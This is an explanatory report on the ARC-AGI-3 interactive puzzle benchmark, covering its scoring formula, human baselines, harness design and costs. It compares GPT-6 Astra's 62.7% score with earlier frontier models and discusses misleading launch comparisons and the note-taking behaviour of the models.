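# GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score compared with earlier frontier models

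## What ARC-AGI-3 tests and how its score is calculated

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark for AI systems that consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. A player, human or machine, has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, launched the benchmark in March 2026. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

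When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026. The scores compare the number of moves a model needs with the number people needed, after some squaring and weighting. They also depend on which games the model played and how much the surrounding software let it remember from one move to the next.

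### Playing ls20

Anyone can try ls20, one of the public games, in a browser. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A list beside it shows the four legal actions, which correspond to up, down, left and right. Other games add a fifth key, an undo, or a click on any cell of the grid. According to ARC Prize's documentation, players of the click games are told that clicking is allowed but not which cells respond to it. Players get no other help, and even the games' names are meaningless codes, because ARC Prize keeps the longer working titles private to avoid giving hints.

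The newcomer presses a key, and a small block moves. A bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter with every move. At some point the block crosses an odd-looking tile, and an icon far away on the screen changes. It isn't obvious that the two events are related.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the mechanics of the preview version of ls20 level by level. The icon is a key, the tile changes the key's shape, and the exit door works only when the shape is right. Level 2 adds objects that refill the shrinking bar, which shows how many steps are left before the level restarts. On level 3 the key's colour starts to matter as well, and by the last level of the preview the player can see only part of the map. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, a blog post by jyesawtellrickson, summarises the goal as matching the target's colour,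 shape and rotation and reaching it before the energy runs out. Anyone who had read that summary first would find ls20 fairly easy, but the test requires players to work it out unaided.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that people need about 10 actions for the first level. Pressing keys at random wins it one time in 355, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize generally requires that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but it accepts some luck on opening levels, which serve as tutorials. Nothing in these games moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help and there is no penalty for taking time to think.

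ARC Prize lists four abilities that the benchmark tests, and ls20 calls for all of them. Exploration means using moves to get information, such as stepping on the odd tile to see what it does. Modelling means turning the result into a rule that predicts the next screen. Goal-setting means working out that the aim is to reach the door with a matching key, although nothing on the screen says so. Planning and execution mean choosing and following a route that crosses the tile the right number of times, passes a refill if necessary and ends at the door, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens. The score does not separate the four abilities, so a model can score zero either because it never guesses the goal or because it guesses the goal but plans badly.

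The designers tried to make the games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue aims of their own. The games contain no letters, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go".

### Three sets of games

ARC Prize divides its 135 games, which it calls environments, into three sets. Anyone can play and study the 25 in the Public set. The Semi-Private set has 55 unpublished environments that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. It is only semi-private because testing sends the games to the companies' servers, where they could leak even under agreements to retain no data. The last 55 are fully private, and ARC Prize reserves them for its prize competition. The scores of 0.5% and 62.7% both come from the Semi-Private set.

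A model's Public and Semi-Private scores can differ greatly. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the Public set and about 1.5% on the Semi-Private set, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%, respectively, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In June, ARC Prize explained the gap by saying it had deliberately made the Public games easier, as it also states in its technical report. But in its current official testing policy, ARC Prize describes the Public games as harder and expects Semi-Private scores to be higher, which the results for both models contradict. Whichever description is right for newer models, a difference between a Public score and a Semi-Private score is not evidence of progress.

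Developers can look at the Public games, train on them, or write software specifically for them, which is a bigger problem than difficulty. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the Public set by replaying recorded human moves. It also revised 15 of the 25 Public games in April 2026, so even two Public scores may come from slightly different versions.

### The people who set the bar

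ARC Prize calibrated the benchmark on members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants were paid roughly $130, plus $5 for every game they finished, and were not told that the test was related to AI. Each person could attempt a game only once, and was prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes and made to stop at 30. They played about nine games a session on average. ARC Prize has given the number of participants as 458, 486 and approximately 500. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives 486, who between them tried 414 candidate games, about three times the number in the benchmark.

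A game qualified only if at least two people independently finished every level. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that every game met this standard, not that most people solved most games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each Public game. All 10 people who tried r11l finished it, compared with 6 of 13 for ls20 and 2 of 14 for bp35. The results for all 25 games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

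ARC Prize uses these sessions to set a human baseline for each level, which is the number of actions against which it measures a model. It ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the median person's count. If the number of people is even, it takes the count of whichever of the middle two used more actions.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April 2026, after it noticed that in at least one game an unlucky early choice, made before the player could know better, put the second-best player's action count out of reach. On the same day it raised the maximum score a model can earn on one level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage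 point. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no later change to the scoring, and its September description of the baseline, the median among players who completed the level, matches the April rule. The scoring therefore changed once between March and September, and the effect was very small compared with a rise of more than 60 points.

Changing the baseline from the second-best human result to the median lowered it more on some levels than on others. On a level that ten people completed, the baseline moved from second place to sixth. On a level that only two or three people completed, such as the last level of bp35, the baseline is still second place.

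Counting only the people who completed a level makes the human baseline harder to match. Someone who gives up on level 3 contributes no action count to that level or any later one, so the baseline for the late levels comes only from people who solved all the earlier ones. A score of 100% therefore represents a capable person who finishes every level. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The forum commenter momom2 called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a dramatic gap. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it applies less to comparisons between models, because every model is scored against the same baseline.

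### From actions to a percentage

The score is officially called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize gives the three-step formula in the 20 April 2026 edition of the *ARC-AGI-3* report.

For a single level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the model took. The level score is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

and an uncompleted level scores 0. Only actions that go to the game count towards *a*. A model can reason for as long as it likes between them at no cost to its score.

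For a game with *n* levels, of which the model completed the first *k*, the game score is

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

The second term is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. The first term caps the game score at the weight of the levels the model completed, however fast it plays. The benchmark score is the plain average of the game scores.

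If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and a model solves it in 40, the ratio is one half. Squaring that gives the model a score of 25% for the level. ARC Prize squares the ratio to clearly separate models that play almost like people from models that solve levels by trying everything.

Now put that level into a small invented game with four levels, the last of which the model fails to solve.

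| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | not solved | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.5 and the weights to 10, so the game score is 45%. This is below the cap of 6/10, or 60%, for solving three of the four levels, so the cap doesn't change the score. The model solved two of those three levels exactly as efficiently as the human baseline but still scored less than half, mostly because the level it missed has the greatest weight. If the benchmark had only one other game and the model scored 100% on it, its total score would be the average of 45% and 100%, which is 72.5%.

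The report sets *n*, the number of levels, at 5 in the formula, although its own design rules require at least six levels and the Public games have between six and ten. The arithmetic is the same for any number of levels.

It is also unclear whether the cap applies before or after squaring. Say the model had needed only 24 actions on level 3, against a baseline of 30. The report's formula cuts the ratio of 1.25 to 1.15 and then squares it, for a level score of about 1.32. But the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum level score, so Banwait writes the formula with the cap applied after squaring. The invented game scores 54.7% if the cap comes before squaring and 49.5% if it comes after. The difference can only matter when a model beats the baseline on some levels of a game and falls short of it on others.

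On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, and a level not completed by then counts as a failure. A completed level is therefore worth at least 4%, since one fifth squared is 4%.

Very different performances could produce a score of 62.7%, so it does not mean that a model solved 62.7% of the games. A model that finished every level of all 55 Semi-Private games, but used about 26% more actions than the human baseline on each one, would score 62.7%. A model that played 34 or 35 of the games perfectly and made no progress in the rest would score about the same. Readers need level-by-level results to tell whether a model can learn all the games but plays them slightly inefficiently, or fails completely at about a third of them.

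### What the model gets to keep

A language model needs a program, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends the model the grid, carries out the action it chooses, and determines how much of the game's history it sees on the next turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal and treats every company's models the same way. In April, ARC Prize still described this way of testing as using no harness.

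A turn begins when the harness sends the model the current screen as text, 4,096 cells written out as numbers, along with the level it has reached and the actions it may take. The standing instructions are short. The version in the technical report begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and goes on to explain that the harness will execute the last action in the reply and carry the whole reply over to the next turn. It doesn't mention that the number of actions matters. (The human testers got the same prompt, according to ARC Prize.)

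The model then reasons privately for as long as its settings allow. By default it has no tools, so it cannot run code or search the web. When it finishes, it writes a visible reply containing one action, either in plain words or in a fixed format that ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* specifies. The reply can also include notes for the model to keep.

The harness then plays the action, adds the new screen and the model's visible reply to the record, and discards the private reasoning. Suppose that on move 12 of ls20 the model works out privately that the odd tile turns the key. Unless it writes this in its reply next to the action, the record on move 13 will contain its moves and the screens but not the conclusion, and the model will have to work it out again.

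OpenAI examined the harness in July 2026 and reported that it drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. Each screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model can see about 40 past screens at most. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the public game vc33 alone. In a game that long, a rule the model noted early on stays in the record only if the model writes it out again.

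How much this lowers a model's score depends partly on how it responds. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models tended to answer with only the action, which left them with no notes. On 1 June 2026 it therefore announced new instructions that explicitly tell the model it can carry context forward, which the old ones had only hinted at. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The launch scores from March and the scores from June onwards thus come from the same kind of harness with slightly different instructions, and the GPT and Gemini models were the most likely to gain from the new wording.

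Each official score comes from a single run. Since September, ARC Prize has also published results from a second setup, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the private reasoning that the Standard harness discards.

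## Astra's score beside those of earlier models

Between March and July 2026, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 30.2%, and in September Astra roughly doubled it. The table below lists scores from the Standard harness on the 55 Semi-Private games. Reasoning effort is a setting, from none to max, that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Costs are based on providers' retail prices.

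| Date (2026) | Model | Company | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | max | 0.5% | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | high | 0.43% | — |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | high | 0.18% | — |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | high | 1.5% | about $10,000 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | max | 7.78% | — |
| 16 July | Grok 4.5 | xAI | — | 0.32% | — |
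| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | — | 30.16% | — |
| 11 August | Grok 4.6 | xAI | — | 2.11% | — |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | max | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | — | 49.8% | — |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | — | 81.2% | — |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | — | 70.3% | — |

### Where the scores come from

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the March score. Opus 4.6 scored highest of four models at launch, and the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the two May scores, the harness and the game set. ARC Prize announced the Opus 4.8 score in a social media thread, which szatkus (2026) copied to Hacker News in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.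 The effort settings up to July are from a chart by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

The July and August scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list with one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and no mention of a harness. They should all be Standard scores, since ARC Prize began publishing Provider Adapter scores only in September, and those for Sol and Opus 5 match the figures that circulated in July. The three autumn scores are second-hand, from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which took them from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. For Astra, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Chollet wrote 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%.

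The scores before July reflect very little successful play. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a Public game called ka59 in 37 actions and failed the second, so it scored 2.04% on that game. Its Semi-Private average of 0.18% over 55 games adds up to a tenth of one perfect game. Opus 4.8's 1.5% adds up to less than one perfect game, Sol's score to about 4, Opus 5's to about 17 and Astra's to between 34 and 35.

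Sol was the first verified frontier model to beat a whole game. Opus 5 then finished five Public games that no model had solved before, which brought the total to six of 25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Anthropic's Fable 5 is missing from the table. The Decoder reported in July, citing ARC Prize, that "Fable-class" models reached around 20%. But ARC Prize's own list, which dates Fable 5 to 9 June, gives no score for it or for Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* on 3 September that Fable 5 still had no published result. The 20% figure is weak evidence because it is a round number reported without a date, an effort setting or a game set. If it is about right, though, Opus 5 beat the best existing model in July by about 10 points rather than 22, and scores rose more steadily up to Astra than they appear to in the official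 results.

Astra led for at most ten weeks, until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44% on 28 September, again without a harness. If that is a Standard score, Astra led for less than four weeks.

Most models remain far behind. On the same list, Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. So only a handful of the strongest models learned to play the games during 2026.

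### The record before Astra

ARC Prize also lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00%, dated 2 September, the same date it gives for GPT-6. If that is a Standard score, the record Astra had to beat was 35.0% rather than Opus 5's 30.2%.

The column mixes scores from the two harnesses, so Google's score for Gemini 3.8 Flash could come from either one. The scores for GPT-6 (99.95%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%) are both Provider Adapter scores. The comparison table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't show which harness produced Google's score, because its ARC-AGI-3 cell for Gemini 3.8 Flash is empty.

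Four models have both a separately reported Standard score and an entry on the list from September or later: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In all four cases, the list entry is higher. If ARC Prize handled Gemini 3.8 Flash the same way, its Standard score is at most 35.0%. In that case, the previous record was between 30.2% and 35.0%, and Astra beat it by 27.7 to 32.5 points.

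Opus 5 is a better baseline than Gemini 3.8 Flash for measuring Astra's improvement, because Opus 5's harness isn't in doubt and Gemini 3.8 Flash came out at almost the same time as Astra. The more cautious claim is that Astra scored at least 1.8 times the previous record.

### How large the jump was

Astra's gain can look unprecedented or ordinary, depending on the unit. The table below compares it with the two previous record-setting gains. It also shows the gain from Sol to Astra, because both are OpenAI models.

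| Step | Days between | Points gained | Ratio of scores | Share of the shortfall removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Sol | 38 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 6% | 1.7 |
| Sol to Opus 5 | 15 | 22.4 | 3.9 | 24% | 1.6 |
| Opus 5 to Astra | 41 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 47% | 1.4 |
| Sol to Astra | 56 | 54.9 | 8.1 | 60% | 3.0 |

Astra's gain over the previous record is the largest of the three in percentage points. It is also the largest as a share of the remaining distance to 100%. Opus 5 fell 69.8 points short, and Astra closed 47% of that gap. Astra's gain is the smallest as a ratio of new score to old, but large ratios are easier to reach from a score near zero, and a score of 30% cannot quadruple because the maximum is 100%.

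The last column is an attempt at a scale that favours neither end. The log-odds of a score *s*, written as a fraction, are

ln( s / (1 − s) )

The log-odds are ln(0.3016/0.6984), or −0.84, for Opus 5 and ln(0.627/0.373), or 0.52, for Astra, a difference of about 1.4. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is as large as a move from 98% to 99%. Astra's gain is slightly smaller than the two before it, which would make progress fast and fairly steady over the whole summer.

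The log-odds rescaling is only illustrative, because log-odds are meant for probabilities and the action-efficiency score is an average of squared and weighted ratios. Another option is to undo the squaring. A model that finished every level at the same fraction of human efficiency would match Opus 4.8's score at 12%, Sol's at 28%, Opus 5's at 55% and Astra's at 79%. On this scale, the step to Opus 5 is the largest, at 27 points compared with 24 for Astra. Astra's jump is the biggest so far on only some of these scales, and nobody has shown that any one of them is the right one.

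Comparing models within each company gives a similar result. OpenAI's score rose from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 7.78% with Sol and 62.7% with Astra, and each step was 3.0 on the log-odds scale. Anthropic's step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was 3.3. Astra took OpenAI's score past 50%, the point around which a given change in log-odds adds the most percentage points.

Luck is another possible explanation, because every official score comes from a single run and ARC Prize publishes no margin of error. One person who replied to the June thread that szatkus copied asked whether anyone could tell the models apart at such low scores, and for the early models nobody can.

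A rough limit on the luck follows from the scoring. Each game score lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the average over 55 games (the typical size of a chance deviation between runs) is at most

√( m(1 − m) / 55 )

where *m* is the average score. This worst case assumes that a model either wins each game perfectly or gets nothing from it, and that every game is equally uncertain. The real noise is probably smaller.

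The worst-case noise in GPT-5.5's score is 0.9 points, more than three times its lead over Opus 4.7. It is 6.2 points for Opus 5 and 6.5 for Astra, which combine to about 9 points for the difference between them. The actual difference is 32.5 points, so a lucky run can't account for it. The 7.6-point difference between Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November is within the worst-case noise, so it is weak evidence of a real change without repeat runs.

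### The June prompt and the spending limit

Two changes in ARC Prize's procedure could distort comparisons across the year. ARC Prize reworded the prompt in June, and in September it published a run that cost far more than its own limit allows.

The primary source for the new wording is an edit to ARC Prize's public testing code, titled "Update default system prompt", which the June thread links to. The six models that ARC Prize did not retest must be the four from launch and the two from May. Opus 4.8 therefore evidently played with the new prompt, as did Sol, Opus 5 and Astra, so this problem does not affect any of the steps in the second table.

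The problem does affect GPT-5.5's 0.43%. With the default prompt, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" to find out how the model was interpreting the games. The official score does not come from that mode. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol may therefore be due to the prompt, but the amount is unknown without a rerun of GPT-5.5. Notes did not guarantee a high score either, since Opus 4.7 described its theories in its replies and scored even lower than GPT-5.5.

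The Decoder reported on a July dispute over whether ARC Prize's official setup used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's interface already had. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. If the complaint is justified, Opus 5 had an advantage over Sol, and part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in interfaces. The comparison between Sol and Astra, both OpenAI models, would still hold as long as ARC Prize used the same interface for both. Astra's measured lead over Opus 5 would, if anything, be too small.

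It is less clear how ARC Prize applied its spending limit. In June, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.8 had exceeded the $10,000 testing limit and that it would introduce a hard maximum per game from then on. Its official testing policy, updated since Astra's release, still says that no single Semi-Private run can exceed $10,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also states that it includes only systems costing less than $10,000. Astra's run at max effort cost $26,098, so ARC Prize didn't apply the rule to Astra. It is unclear whether ARC Prize applied it to earlier models and cut their games short. An interrupted game would count against a model because ARC Prize marks anything unfinished as incorrect.

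The limit seems to have made no difference for the models up to June. The estimated $40,000 for retesting the first six averages less than $7,000 each, well under the limit. Opus 4.8 went over it, but ARC Prize published the score anyway, before the hard maximum existed.

Sol was tested after the hard maximum took effect, but it was cheaper to run. TNW puts Astra's price at two and a half times Sol's for the same amount of text, so a $10,000 limit on Sol allowed about as much reading and writing as $25,000 does with Astra, which is almost exactly what Astra used. OpenAI also had good reason to look for unfair treatment, but when its staff reviewed Sol's attempts in July, they blamed the discarded reasoning and the loss of old messages, and did not mention games that ended at the spending limit.

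The evidence is thinnest for Opus 5. A per-game limit may have ended some of its games, and the June thread does not give the amount. But to explain Astra's lead, the limit would have had to lower Opus 5's score by the equivalent of 18 perfect games out of 55.

A spending limit would also mostly cut short games that were already going badly. ARC Prize's June thread describes Opus 4.8 on the Public game dc22, where it cleared three levels and then used about 490 actions on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another. Games like this are the expensive ones, and a larger budget would probably have led Opus 4.8 to another theory rather than a solution.

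So the limit could have lowered Opus 5's score somewhat, and ARC Prize could show whether it did by publishing how many of Opus 5's games ended because of cost. But the limit is very unlikely to account for most of a 32.5-point gap.

### What a game costs

Astra's run cost an average of about $475 per game across 55 games, compared with about $182 per game for Opus 4.8. Astra cost 2.6 times as much and scored about 42 times as high.

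Much of the expense comes from rereading, because a language model has to process the whole record again before each move, up to the Standard harness's limit of 175,000 characters. Providers charge by the token, and most of these characters count as roughly one token each. At Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a full record once costs about $1.75, before any discount for text that the provider has recently processed. A game that takes a few hundred actions can easily cost hundreds of dollars, even if the model generates little reasoning. Playing well saves money, since a model that finishes sooner rereads the record fewer times. At lower effort settings, Astra scored worse and its runs cost more.

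Astra cost 37 times as much as the human testers, who cost $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. That figure is based on the $115 session fee in ARC Prize's September post, which is slightly less than the roughly $130 in its other accounts.

Many of those human attempts failed, however. If people finished the Semi-Private games as often as the Public ones, about 42% of the time, each completed game cost about $30 in fees and $5 in bonus. Astra's score is equivalent to 34 or 35 perfect games, so its bill comes to about $760 per perfect game. That makes the ratio of Astra's cost to the human cost closer to 20 than 40. The comparison is loose because a completed human game is not necessarily a perfect one.

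Both figures depend partly on convention. Retail prices include any provider margin, and ARC Prize notes that the testers' fee mainly pays for their time and willingness to take part. It estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses in a session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity.

### The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%

In September, most readers saw scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Both are scores on the Semi-Private set, but Astra was tested with the Provider Adapter setup and Sol with the Standard setup.

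OpenAI put the two scores side by side in the table that accompanied Astra's launch, with Opus 5's 30.2%, also a Standard score. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had run Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but did not mention that the other two models had run without those changes. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later published a correction in which it named its own articles among those at fault.

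The correct comparison under the Standard harness is 62.7% with 7.8%, a gain of 54.9 points and a ratio of 8.1. The mismatch inflates the gain to 92.1 points and the ratio to 12.8.

A fair comparison under the other setup requires a score for Sol with the same two settings. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, opened by kibae, the commenter intenex quoted a statement from OpenAI that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with Astra's harness. ARC Prize did not measure that score. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, Astra scored a little over three times as much as Sol when both kept their reasoning, a far smaller ratio than the launch table implied. intenex called the table "extremely misleading", and the complaint is fair, because a difference that roughly quadruples Sol's score by OpenAI's estimate should not be left to a footnote. intenex also suspected that OpenAI had left Sol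 at 7.8% because raising it would have meant rerunning Opus 5 on similar terms, but that is speculation.

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave Astra's score as 98.6% instead of 99.9%, according to TNW, which listed the change among several that OpenAI made to its launch figures. OpenAI probably replaced the score at max effort with the higher score at high effort. In ARC Prize's table, Astra's Provider Adapter score is 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI says in its notes that it reports the best result at any effort.

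In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels. He did not name a harness, so readers could make a similar mistake about which run he meant. According to ARC Prize's own post, the figure comes from the Provider Adapter run at max effort, which scored 98.6%, not the run that scored 62.7%.

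## The view that Astra marks a step change in learning new environments

Greg Kamradt wrote in a September post for ARC Prize that Astra "represents a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities." In a statement in OpenAI's launch announcement, he called Astra the best model ARC Prize had tested and said it had improved both at solving novel environments and in "how efficiently it learns to do so." OpenAI itself says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it scores too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure further progress. That is true of the Provider Adapter run, where Astra scored 99.9%, but its 62.7% score in the Standard run left plenty of room for later models to improve.

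ARC Prize cares about efficiency because it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Kamradt does not call Astra AGI, but a model that learns unfamiliar games with no more practice than a person needs would meet part of that definition.

François Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He was probably referring to his February 2026 prediction, quoted by the Hacker News user z7, that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". Astra scored 99.9% about half a year after the benchmark's launch.

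Chollet had also written in February that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted the benchmark directly. The early date could mean that models learn better than he expected, or that companies targeted the test. The early date also depends on the setup. With the Standard harness, the best score in November was 81.2%, and the year in Chollet's forecast runs until early 2027.

Chollet had already used the phrase "step-function" in December 2024 to describe OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). A step function is flat, jumps, and is flat again. o3 fits that pattern well because, as Chollet noted, earlier GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. Astra fits it less well because the ARC-AGI-3 record had already climbed from 1.5% to 30.2% in the eight weeks before 24 July. The scores alone are weak evidence for a step, and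 much of ARC Prize's case comes from watching how Astra played.

### What Astra wrote down

ARC Prize said that Astra "builds the most precise symbolic model of novel environments we've seen", in a post reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). A symbolic model describes a scene as named objects, quantities and rules rather than as a picture. ARC Prize keeps replays that show a model's written replies next to its moves. Kamradt's post includes four fragments of Astra's notes from the Public games s5i5 and wa30.

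| Game and frame | Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| s5i5, frame 219 | `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The current state |
| s5i5, frame 219 | `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan |
| s5i5, frame 235 | `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | The controls |
| wa30, frame 708 | `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | Time and position |

In s5i5 the player clicks controls that rotate coloured parts or change their length. Astra names each part by its colour number. In the first note, "L8" is the level and "hub q2" is the hub's rotation, perhaps counted in quarter turns. The arrow presumably means the colour-8 part points down. "14=1" gives the colour-14 part a length of 1.

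The second note is a plan to lengthen the colour-8 part to 3, pull the colour-10 part back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 part to 1. Lengthening a part only to shorten it again makes sense if something has to happen in between, so Astra seems to have planned through an intermediate position.

The third note lists what the buttons do. Assuming minus means shorten and plus means lengthen, clicking cell (39,4) shortens the colour-9 part, (49,18) rotates, and (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 part.

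The note from wa30 tracks the player, who on turn 5 is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The game was at frame 708 by then, so Astra must have restarted its turn count, perhaps for a new level or a new plan.

Kamradt writes that Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules, but none of the four fragments contains an explicit rule. The key to the buttons comes closest, because each entry implies that clicking a particular button makes a particular part longer.

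Notes this short are useful in the Standard harness, which discards private reasoning and old screens. The key to the buttons takes up about 40 characters, roughly a hundredth of one screen, so Astra can afford to copy it forward for as long as it needs it. By frame 219 of s5i5 it had cleared seven levels in at most 218 moves, about 31 per level, and the harness would have dropped the early screens long before. (ARC Prize does not label the harness behind each fragment, but it describes them as notes that Astra chose to carry forward, which is how the Standard harness works.)

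### How earlier models went wrong

In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its staff wrote out the correct strategy for each Public game, had AI coding tools compare each model's reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring kinds of failure.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 that another applied paint. It never worked out that it had to use them together, and scored 0%.

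Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game with the key and the exit door, as Breakout, and explained cd82 with the physics of falling sand. It then used its moves to test ideas from the wrong game.

Sometimes a model cleared a level but inferred the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 after wrongly inferring that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough to clear despite this error. Level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them.

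ARC Prize described the difference between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in terms of compression, which means reducing many observations to one short theory. Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory. GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea among several others but didn't commit to it. On ar25, where two objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

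Claude Opus 4.8 did better on the same game in June. By frame 5, ARC Prize reported, it had noted that blue moved left 3 while orange moved right 3, as reflections about column 31. In algebra, an object at column *x* has its mirror image at column

x′ = 2 · 31 − x = 62 − x

so one short equation predicts the result of every sideways move. Opus 4.8 cleared the level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 had needed 136.

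ARC Prize said that Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had interpreted them as pictures. On dc22, a maze with toggles, Opus 4.7 used 295 actions and 17 resets without identifying which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 worked out the toggles by frame 30, well before it got stuck on level 4. Opus 4.8 made no progress on tr87, a game on which most models make some.

ARC Prize's two accounts of how Opus 4.7 played ar25 contradict each other. In May it wrote that the model had correctly read the mirrored movement by step 4. In June it wrote that the model had got through by brute force and never put the rule into words. The game score of 0.15% shows only that the win was slow, since clearing the first level at human speed earns about 2% to 5% of a game. Because the same organisation read one replay in two ways, descriptions of what a model "understood", including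 favourable ones of Astra, deserve some caution.

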